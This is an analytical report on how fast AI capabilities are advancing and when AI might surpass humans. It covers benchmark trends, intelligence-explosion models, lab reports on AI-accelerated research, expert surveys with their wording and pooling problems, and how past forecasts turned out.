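The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, is less tied to software. Epoch AI reported in a September 2026 data insight that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, it gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, which was above that trend and five points higher than the previous best, GPT-6 Astra's 169.

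Progress looks like a straight line on this index, while METR's time horizon grows exponentially. Ho and colleagues show that the two are compatible. On their original scale, the best models' scores rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). They found that a model's time horizon is roughly proportional to e^(3.69C), where C is its score, so a year's gain of 0.55 multiplies the horizon by about 7.6.

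Neither scale shows where AI passes people in general. The index includes no human score, and no particular length of METR's time horizon marks human-level ability. A system that could do everything a person can, given enough time, would have an infinite horizon, because its chance of success relative to a person's would not fall as tasks got longer. So if AI reaches that level, its time horizon must grow faster than exponentially at some point. No one knows when that might begin, and forecasts based on the trend are very sensitive to the timing.

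### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people could design an even better one, which is a reason to expect progress to speed up. He called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

Recursive improvement can start before any machine reaches that level, and it does not require a program to rewrite its own code. Genewein and colleagues describe two other routes. AI can produce data, tools and proofs that help train its successors. AlphaZero, for example, learned from its own games without any change to its design. Groups of AI systems can also divide work and specialise, then use the resources they save to grow.

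A simple equation shows how much depends on the strength of the feedback:

dA/dt = cA^k.

A is AI's ability, and dA/dt is how fast it grows. The constant c sets the overall pace, and k sets how much a gain in ability speeds up further gains. The table starts from A = 1 and uses c = 0.5.

| Years from start | Ability if k = 0.5 | Ability if k = 1 | Ability if k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
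| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | Grows without bound |

When k is 1, ability grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. When k is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. When k is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time. With k = 1.5, the first doubling takes about 14 months, the second ten and the third seven. No real machine would become infinitely capable. Genewein and colleagues expect limits of some kind to bend the curve into an S shape long before that, but nobody knows when.

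AI can pass people without an explosion. If human level is 4 on this imaginary scale, AI reaches it after two years when k is 1.5, 2.8 years when k is 1, and four years when k is 0.5. The value of k has some effect on when AI passes people, but a much larger effect on how far ahead it is soon afterwards.

### What k stands for

k is roughly the percentage by which progress speeds up when AI becomes 1% more capable and everything else stays the same. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop behind this speed-up into stages. More capable AI does more research labour, which adds to the total research effort. That effort also includes computing power for experiments, and more of it produces more capable AI.

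Suppose a 1% gain in AI ability provides 3% more research labour, but experiments take as long as before, so total research effort rises by only 1.5%. If progress is proportional to effort, it also speeds up by 1.5% (k = 1.5), and an explosion follows. But if the easy discoveries come first, and each 1% gain in ability makes the next discovery 1% harder, progress speeds up by only about 0.5% (k = 0.5), and the feedback gradually weakens. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a modest change in one stage of the feedback can prevent an explosion.

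Nobody has measured k well, partly because there is no agreed unit for A. If A is METR's time horizon, steady exponential growth means that k is 1, but the same progress gives a k of 0 if A is Epoch's index, which rises in a straight line. Anyone who claims that k is above 1 therefore has to name the scale and explain why it is the right one.

The record is also short. In the table, the abilities for the three values of k differ by at most 14% after one year, and measurements of real models are much noisier than that. Spending, chips and the number of human researchers have all grown at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of any acceleration came from AI. The value of k might also change, since it could be high while AI takes over routine programming and fall once the remaining work is slow experiments.

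### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most careful case against an explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence is an extraordinary claim and so needs very strong evidence, which its defenders have not given. His main reasons for doubt are:

- **Ideas get harder to find.** Keeping up Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.
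- **Bottlenecks.** A process speeds up only as much as its slowest essential part allows. Better programs do not build chip factories faster.
- **Physical limits.** Energy, materials and the size of atoms constrain how far hardware can improve.
- **Diminishing returns.** Computing power has grown exponentially, while performance in areas such as chess has often improved only linearly.

Companies and economies already show that a feedback loop need not lead to an explosion. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes Naam's 2010 argument about the chipmaker Intel. Intel used its chips to run simulations for designing better chips, then used those chips to design better ones again. It grew quickly for a time, and then its growth slowed. Vinding adds that even with a million times as many agents writing software, shortages of hardware and energy would soon limit progress.

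Intel's example is good evidence that self-improvement can be slow, but Intel could not copy its engineers. Genewein and colleagues make this point in reply to the claim that ideas get harder to find. Training 18 times as many human researchers takes decades. If AI could do the same work, tenfold annual growth in effective compute would supply 18 times as many artificial researchers in about 15 months. Without growth in spending, this would take nearly two years. They acknowledge that the extra researchers would still have to wait for experiments.

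The chess example depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings use the Elo system, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, whether the two are beginners or masters. A linear rise in rating therefore means exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad is right that more hardware adds fewer rating points than one might hope, but those points can still be enough to leave every human player far behind.

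He reasonably asks for evidence and doubts that growth could keep accelerating for long. But a short burst could still take AI well past people before any of the obstacles he describes stopped it. His argument is therefore stronger against the claim that AI could gain almost unlimited abilities than against the claim that it could outperform us.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question the focus on ability. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products, and the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until they replaced layouts built around one central steam engine with layouts that put power wherever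 workers needed it, which took about forty years.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a human pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Before a hospital can entrust patients to a new model, even one that did well on a benchmark, it has to test the model, train staff, change its procedures and decide who is liable when something goes wrong. They also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

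The normal-technology view fits the evidence on real work better than more dramatic forecasts. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that METR's latest results on open-ended tasks did not surprise him, according to Newsroom America. But slow adoption elsewhere would do little to slow a feedback loop inside AI companies, because their research is mostly digital, they know the tools well, and they don't need outside customers to adopt them first. A company might build a system that outperforms people at AI research while most hospitals still use ten-year-old software. The normal-technology view is therefore mainly a claim about when the rest of society would feel the effects.

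### The frictions and what might offset them

Genewein and colleagues list seven things that could slow or stop progress from AGI to superintelligence, along with what might counter each. They leave open which will prove serious.

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good new material for training | Simulations, and data that models produce and improve |
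| Money and resources | Spending, chips and energy can't keep growing fast enough | Income from AI, and greater efficiency |
| The current method | Large neural networks may never reach AGI | New methods, which weaker AI could help to find |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | AI that needs fewer experiments to find good ideas |
| Abstraction barrier | Models may be unable to form new concepts from raw data | Very large groups of AI systems, or learning from direct experience |
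| Evaluation | Developers lack fast, reliable ways to judge general ability above human level | AI that helps to write and mark tests |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public anger lead governments to cap progress | Competition between companies and between countries |

Evaluation may be the most important of these for recursive improvement. A system that improves itself needs to tell whether a change made it better, and a research plan is much harder to check than a proof or a program. METR recently tried the remedy in the table by asking models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Later models may do better, but for now these results suggest that the feedback loop could be strong in programming and mathematics and weak in work that depends on judgement.

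A shortage of data looks less likely to stop progress, because developers can run a model for longer on each problem, keep its best answers and train the next model on them. A shortage of money may be harder to overcome. Genewein and colleagues expect funding to be a major obstacle if progress depends mainly on building more hardware, and a minor one if it comes mainly from better algorithms. Adding chips also creates an engineering problem, because moving data between them takes up a growing share of the time.

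People could also choose to slow AI development. Genewein and colleagues think a large accident could make further development politically impossible even if it were technically feasible. They also say international agreement is hard to reach, because a country that slows down alone may fear falling behind its rivals.

### What the laboratories report

The best place to look for a feedback loop is inside the companies that build AI. Anthropic's figure below comes from its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. Decrypt reported Google DeepMind's finding in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), and The News International reported the DeepMind chief's later remarks in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Udinmwen (2026) covers OpenAI's results in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

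| Source | What it reported | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for August 2026 | Claude led 26% of research and development work, up from under 1% in February | The company's estimate, using ratings from its own models |
| Google DeepMind, October 2026 | No significant speed-up, although AI wrote most production code | Internal index of capability, which rose at a steady rate |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, November 2026 | Recursive self-improvement was a major factor in recent gains | Interview |
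| OpenAI, November 2026 | Agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on software for running models | Internal measurements |

The two statements from Google DeepMind could both be true, though they seem to conflict. If research is getting harder, AI might do a growing share of it and still only keep progress at its old rate. Conditions may also have changed between October and late November. The October finding deserves more weight for now because it is based on measurements. Google DeepMind also reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment.

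Anthropic's 26% is a share of work, not a rate of progress. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The speed-up could be larger if Claude also helps with work that people lead. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with measures such as how much code OpenAI's researchers write, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

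METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how fast its models were improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

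Outsiders cannot check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's public account was more cautious. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company wrote in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

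*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that doubling the rate of AI progress takes about four to nine times as much research labour. Suppose hardware and algorithms used to contribute equally to progress. If hardware keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power for experiments does not speed up, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Cotra raises her estimate to roughly ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about twelve times.

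A tenfold increase is hard to reconcile with the 26% figure. If Claude led about a quarter of the work, people, with its help, would have had to do the other three-quarters more than seven times as fast as before. Claude's share may have grown since August, and the 26% may leave out a great deal of help it gave on work that people led. But the mismatch is a good reason to treat the tenfold estimate as a rough guess.

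Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, thinks METR's findings strongly suggest that better AI provides much more research labour. They also count against the view that a shortage of computing power would cancel out any gain from extra labour, since progress roughly doubled without faster growth in computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, likewise stresses that METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration. But Davidson notes that a shortage could still appear later, and that some algorithms may work only in much larger models. He concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but "could go either way".

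He also expects that fully automating AI research would make AI progress two to three times as fast, even if the feedback were too weak to cause an explosion. If time horizons grew three times as fast as they have since 2023, AI would go from tasks that take a person 12 hours to tasks that take a working year in less than eleven months.

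## What experts expect, and how far to trust them

Trends in chips, benchmarks and research labour are consistent with a wide range of dates for AI overtaking human intelligence. Surveys offer another kind of evidence, because researchers and skilled forecasters can consider factors that trend lines leave out. Their answers range from the late 2020s to the next century. Some of that spread reflects real disagreement, but much of it comes from whom the surveyors asked, how they worded their questions and how they combined the answers.

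### The largest survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Their pooled answers gave a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers would be feasible by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The pooled chance that machines could take over every occupation reached 10% in 2037 and 50% only in 2116.

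Similar surveys in 2016 and 2022 asked the same two questions.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey had nearly four times as many respondents as the one before and covered six venues instead of two. But researchers from the four new venues gave similar answers to the rest, so the larger sample probably doesn't explain the shift. Researchers also didn't become more optimistic about everything, as respondents to the later surveys put 15 of 18 narrower tasks from the 2016 survey further off than the 2016 respondents had.

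Grace and colleagues also asked what would follow HLMI. They described the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. On a separate question, respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions was 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty.

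So the typical researcher expected a long interval between machines that first outperform human workers and machines that vastly outperform them. If HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, and vastly superior AI has a 60% chance of following within thirty years, then vastly superior AI has at least a 30% chance of existing by 2077. That figure is rough because it comes from multiplying answers that the surveyors pooled in different ways.

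### Tasks, occupations and the wording of questions

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is strange. A job consists mostly of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job too. FAOL should come no later than HLMI, yet the pooled answers put it 69 years later. For both questions, respondents were told to consider what was feasible rather than what employers would adopt, and to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

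Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap, but they point out some differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about specific jobs first may make it harder to believe that a machine could do everything. Respondents may also think of a job as more than the sum of its tasks.

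Two people can cite 2047 and 2116 as "what AI researchers think" and both quote the survey correctly, even though the dates are for almost the same event.

The surveyors' third approach was to ask researchers how much of the distance to human level their own area had covered since they joined it. If someone started ten years ago and thinks her area has come a third of the way since, the other two thirds would take twenty more years at that rate. The median result was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the HLMI question and far from the 93 years for FAOL. This is some reason to take the HLMI date more seriously, although the method assumes steady progress, and most respondents said that progress in their area had sped up.

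Another experiment in the survey varied only which number respondents supplied. Half estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability after three set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI, the first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, while the second group's put it 34 years away.

These answers contradict each other. Anyone who thinks there is a 50% chance within 17 years should give at least a 50% chance within 20, but the group asked for probabilities did not reach 50% until much later. The surveyors assigned people to the two groups at random, so the difference almost certainly comes from the way the question was asked. It is about as large as the 13 years by which a year of progress shortened the forecast for HLMI. However, even the 34-year answer was shorter than the 2022 survey's 37 years,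 which combined both versions, so the move towards earlier dates seems to be real.

Wording can matter far more when probabilities are small. In a 2023 study of existential risk, people who estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. People who were asked to answer in the form "1 in X", and were given examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

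### Pooling the answers

To combine thousands of forecasts into one, Grace and colleagues drew a smooth curve through each respondent's three answers, showing how the chance of HLMI rises over time, and then took the mean of all the curves. This average curve crosses 50% in 2047, which is not necessarily a year that a typical respondent would have named.

Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 20% and 10%. The mean is

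(90% + 20% + 10%) / 3 = 40%,

while the median, the answer in the middle, is 20%. If the most confident researcher came down from 90% to 60%, the mean would fall to 30% and the median would not move. A mean gives weight to how sure the minority is, which seems right if the minority might know something. A median is better protected against a few careless or extreme answers. In this example, two of the three researchers think HLMI by 2040 is unlikely, and none of them would recognise 40% as their own view.

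The curves are gamma distributions, which always climb to 100%, so the method treats HLMI as certain to arrive eventually. A researcher who thinks there is a fair chance that it never will can't fully express that view.

Individual researchers in the 2023 survey still disagreed by many decades. The confidence interval for the average forecast was narrower than in 2022 only because more people answered, so it does not indicate agreement.

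### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, has run a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel since mid-2025. The survey began with more than 300 experts from universities, AI companies, economics and policy, about 1,400 members of the public, and 60 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

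The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median expert's central estimate was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a central estimate of 2047.

A reader could easily take 2050 for the year by which experts think AGI is more likely than not, but that date applies only if AGI arrives this century. Allowing for the 20% chance that it does not, the chance by 2050 is

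0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

By 2065 the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%, so it passes 50% in the late 2050s. This calculation is also rough, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. But it moves the experts' date by seven or eight years, even though their answers are the same.

The institute also describes AGI in two ways. In the main text, AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. In a footnote, it is a commercial system that exceeds "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

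A system that beat nine out of ten lawyers, accountants and programmers, but not the best of them, could satisfy the main text and fail the footnote. The footnote could instead be met, and the main text failed, by a system that beat the best people at most tasks but was very bad at therapy. The footnote is probably the better guide to what the panel was forecasting, because it looks more like the wording of a survey question. Both versions leave out physical work, which HLMI includes, and the footnote also sets no limit on cost, so the machine could cost more than the worker. Both differences make the footnote's target easier to reach than HLMI, yet the panel's date is later than the 2023 survey's date of 2047.

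Panel members also seem to expect fairly modest effects from very capable AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth wave, from June and July 2026, in which the panel considered what would follow from slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. Even with rapid progress, the median expert expected advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050. That is more than double the recent rate, but it is hard to reconcile with technology that advances ten times faster. The median expert put the chance of growth of 10% or more at one in ten.

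### Forecasting a vote

The AGI question is also unusual in asking for the chance that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The institute uses questions of this kind so it can score them later, since there may never be an official announcement that AGI has arrived. But the answers then depend on how panelists expect their colleagues to judge the machines, as well as on what they expect the machines to be able to do.

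An earlier question, from the first wave in 2025, was more problematic. Panel members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would be closest to this scenario.

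The question had actually asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. Imagine one expert who thinks that rapid progress has a 50% chance and that everyone would recognise it, and another who is sure that it won't happen but expects half the panel to say that it has. Both should answer 50%. An expert who puts the chance of rapid progress at 20%, and expects 90% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 10% if it does not, should answer

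0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%.

After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The correction cannot establish what respondents meant by their answers. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question, and others probably did too.

Critics also objected that the slow scenario was ambitious. In it, AI handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots load dishwashers in some homes. Respondents had no option for less progress, and calling this scenario "slow" may have shifted their sense of what was normal. A member of the institute's team replied that respondents only had to pick the closest match, so a world with less progress would still count as slow. Some respondents had complained instead that the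 slow scenario had already happened. The two complaints suggest that people can read the same description and picture quite different systems.

### The choice of respondents

Forecasts have varied with who was asked since the first well-known survey of this kind. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The 170 people who replied gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance. Participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence also gave 2040, while highly cited AI researchers gave 2050. In the 2016 survey, which had 352 respondents, Asian researchers expected HLMI in 30 years and North American researchers in 74. In all three surveys that Grace and colleagues compare, people with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner.

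Profession seems to matter less. In the first three waves of the expert panel, the institute made 408 comparisons between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. It found a statistically significant difference in 32 of them, when chance alone would produce about 20. Belonging to a community that worries about powerful AI makes a much larger difference.

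In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing each job better and more cheaply than people. The median date by which respondents gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving was 2033, and the middle half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. Several respondents said their dates would have been earlier if the definition had excluded physical jobs, one by one to three years.

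The table gives the 50% dates from each survey. It also includes a survey that Epoch AI analysed, in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Most of them had heard about it through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts.

| When | Who answered | What has to happen | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 researchers and conference participants | Machines do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
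| 2016 | 352 AI researchers | HLMI | 2061 |
| October 2023 | AI researchers | HLMI | 2047 |
| October 2023 | AI researchers | FAOL | 2116 |
| Around the start of 2025 | AI Digest's forecasters | HLMI | 2030 |
| February 2026 | 59 leaders in AI safety | Machines could do over 90% of 2025 roles | 2033 |
| April to May 2026 | Experts on the panel | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if by 2100 |
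| April to May 2026 | Superforecasters on the panel | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if by 2100 |

The safety leaders' definition is worded much like FAOL, but their date is 83 years earlier. Some of this gap comes from their lower threshold of 90%, and some from more than two years of rapid progress between the surveys. The AI Digest's forecasters answered only about a year after the AI researchers and used much the same definition of HLMI, but their date was 17 years earlier. Differences in who took part probably explain most of that gap.

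People who think AGI is a century away have little reason to spend their careers preparing for it, so few of them will attend a summit on it. One critic added that the organisers invite people partly because they share a set of ideas, give them essays by prominent members of the same circle, and then present the group's views as those of the field. An organiser agreed that the event selects for people focused on existential risk, but replied that many attendees had settled views before they read anything.

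None of this shows that the group is wrong. People might also join it because they have studied the question more closely than most AI researchers, whose expertise is in building systems rather than predicting them. The heads of AI companies have given even earlier dates. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Company leaders see unreleased models before anyone else, but they also have an incentive to impress investors.

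### Forecasts built from a model

The AI Futures Project is a research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research. It publishes its reasoning as well as its forecast dates. It mostly forecasts a narrower milestone called the Automated Coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

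One of their methods starts from uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

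The result depends heavily on present uplift, which nobody knows well. A METR study estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who rely on AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put it at about 4 in an internal survey. With the same doubling time, a starting value of 4 gives a date of autumn 2027, while 1.04 gives spring 2030. Readers who disagree with the result can see which number to dispute, which is rarely possible with a survey.

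The forecasters also adjust their model's results. The model gives the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030, and Halstead lowers this to 60% to allow for unnoticed mistakes. Eli Lifland similarly moved an earlier model's date for a slightly stronger milestone from December 2028 to 2030, and now thinks the later date looks more accurate.

All of these dates assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible and that governments don't slow it down. A forecast of what will actually happen should therefore give later dates. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published another update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

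Explicit models do not necessarily agree any better than people do. Grace and colleagues list several earlier models whose median dates for human-level or transformative AI include 2052, 2064 and some time after 3000.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

We won't be able to check forecasts for 2050 for a long time, but we can already check many shorter-term ones. In those, forecasters fairly consistently underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests.

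An early example comes from *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), which reviews predictions of scores on two benchmarks, one of competition mathematics and the other of exam questions from many subjects. After the first year, the actual scores were at the far upper end of what the forecasters had thought possible.

The largest test of expert forecasts so far is a 2022 tournament on existential risk with 169 participants. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. Experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the progress that AI made on four tests, and superforecasters had given 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given that outcome a probability of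 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%.

The same forecasters expected too much of climate technology. Experts' median forecast was that machines would be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So their underestimate of AI did not come from a general pessimism about technology.

Later panels have also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a late-2025 survey round in which the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. A reader of the post pointed out that this was only five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved three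 between them. The forecast was still badly wrong, but the five-year gap makes the error look larger than it was.

In the eighth wave, the panel predicted the longest task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, as measured by METR. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. At the rate of progress METR has measured since 2023, AI would reach the experts' median in about two and a half weeks, and more than seven months of the year were left.

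The panel's longer forecast looks doubtful for the same reason. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. When the survey opened, AI could complete 1.5-hour tasks at that reliability. Task length would have to double 2.4 times to reach eight hours, which would take until August 2027 even at the slower rate that METR measured from 2019. The experts must either have expected progress to slow a great deal or not have worked out what the trend implied.

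Mathematics surprised the experts most. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 30% or less. Claude helped to prove one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. An even spread of the median forecast over the period would give less than a one in ten chance of a solution by then.

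One unlikely event does not refute a forecast, since events with a one in ten chance should happen about a tenth of the time. Several in a row are stronger evidence against the forecasts, but these were not independent. Competition problems, exam questions and open conjectures all became easier for AI for related reasons, including larger models and training in step-by-step reasoning. Forecasters who did not foresee those advances would have underestimated AI's progress on all three.

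Recent forecasts by people who follow AI closely have been better. Epoch AI compared the median predictions of the AI Digest's forecasters with what happened by the end of 2025.

| What they forecast | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human experts' baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
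| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The respondents predicted benchmark scores well, except on Cybench and, to a lesser extent, OSWorld. Some had help on FrontierMath, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. They were less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory. Public concern was less than a third of what they expected. Revenue was nearly twice what they expected, even though they were probably among the people most optimistic about AI.

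The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that, taken naively, this record puts the world roughly on track for HLMI in 2030, the forecasters' median date. But the same post reports that those who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. Someone might correctly predict high benchmark scores for next year and still expect HLMI later, thinking that the tests leave out most of what makes people useful. The survey's organisers also disagree about what its respondents were predicting. The post describes HLMI as AI that beats people at every cognitive task, while Epoch AI's definition seems to include physical work.

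The 2022 tournament supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute found no relationship between how accurate people were on short-term questions and how dangerous they thought the coming century would be. It also found that individual experts and superforecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably but still did not beat that rule.

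For the next year or two, a trend line deserves at least as much weight as a panel's forecast, and any correction to the panel's benchmark forecasts should probably be upwards. It is much less clear that a date of 2047 or 2050 should move earlier by a similar amount, because those dates depend on abilities that the benchmarks may not measure. The next large set of tournament questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

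## What humans would be second in

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and chess programs have since become far stronger than any human player. Players now trust the programs' evaluations over their own when reviewing a game. But people still run the tournaments and win the prize money, and they can switch the programs off. Hardly anyone thinks a chess program matters more morally than the person it beats.

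"Second place" can therefore mean at least five different things.

| Ranking | What being second would involve | Does it follow from being second in ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Machines do better at the tasks people care about | It is the same thing |
| Power | Machines' aims prevail when they conflict with people's | No, but some abilities make it more likely |
| Economic value | An hour of a machine's work is worth more than an hour of a person's | Yes, unless customers prefer a person, but people's pay could still rise |
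| Authority | People should accept a machine's judgement over their own | Often on questions of fact, but not on what to want |
| Moral standing | Machines' interests count for more than people's | No |

These rankings could change at different times. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *If We Succeed* (2022) that even in ability, AI won't overtake people at a single moment, because its abilities are so uneven.

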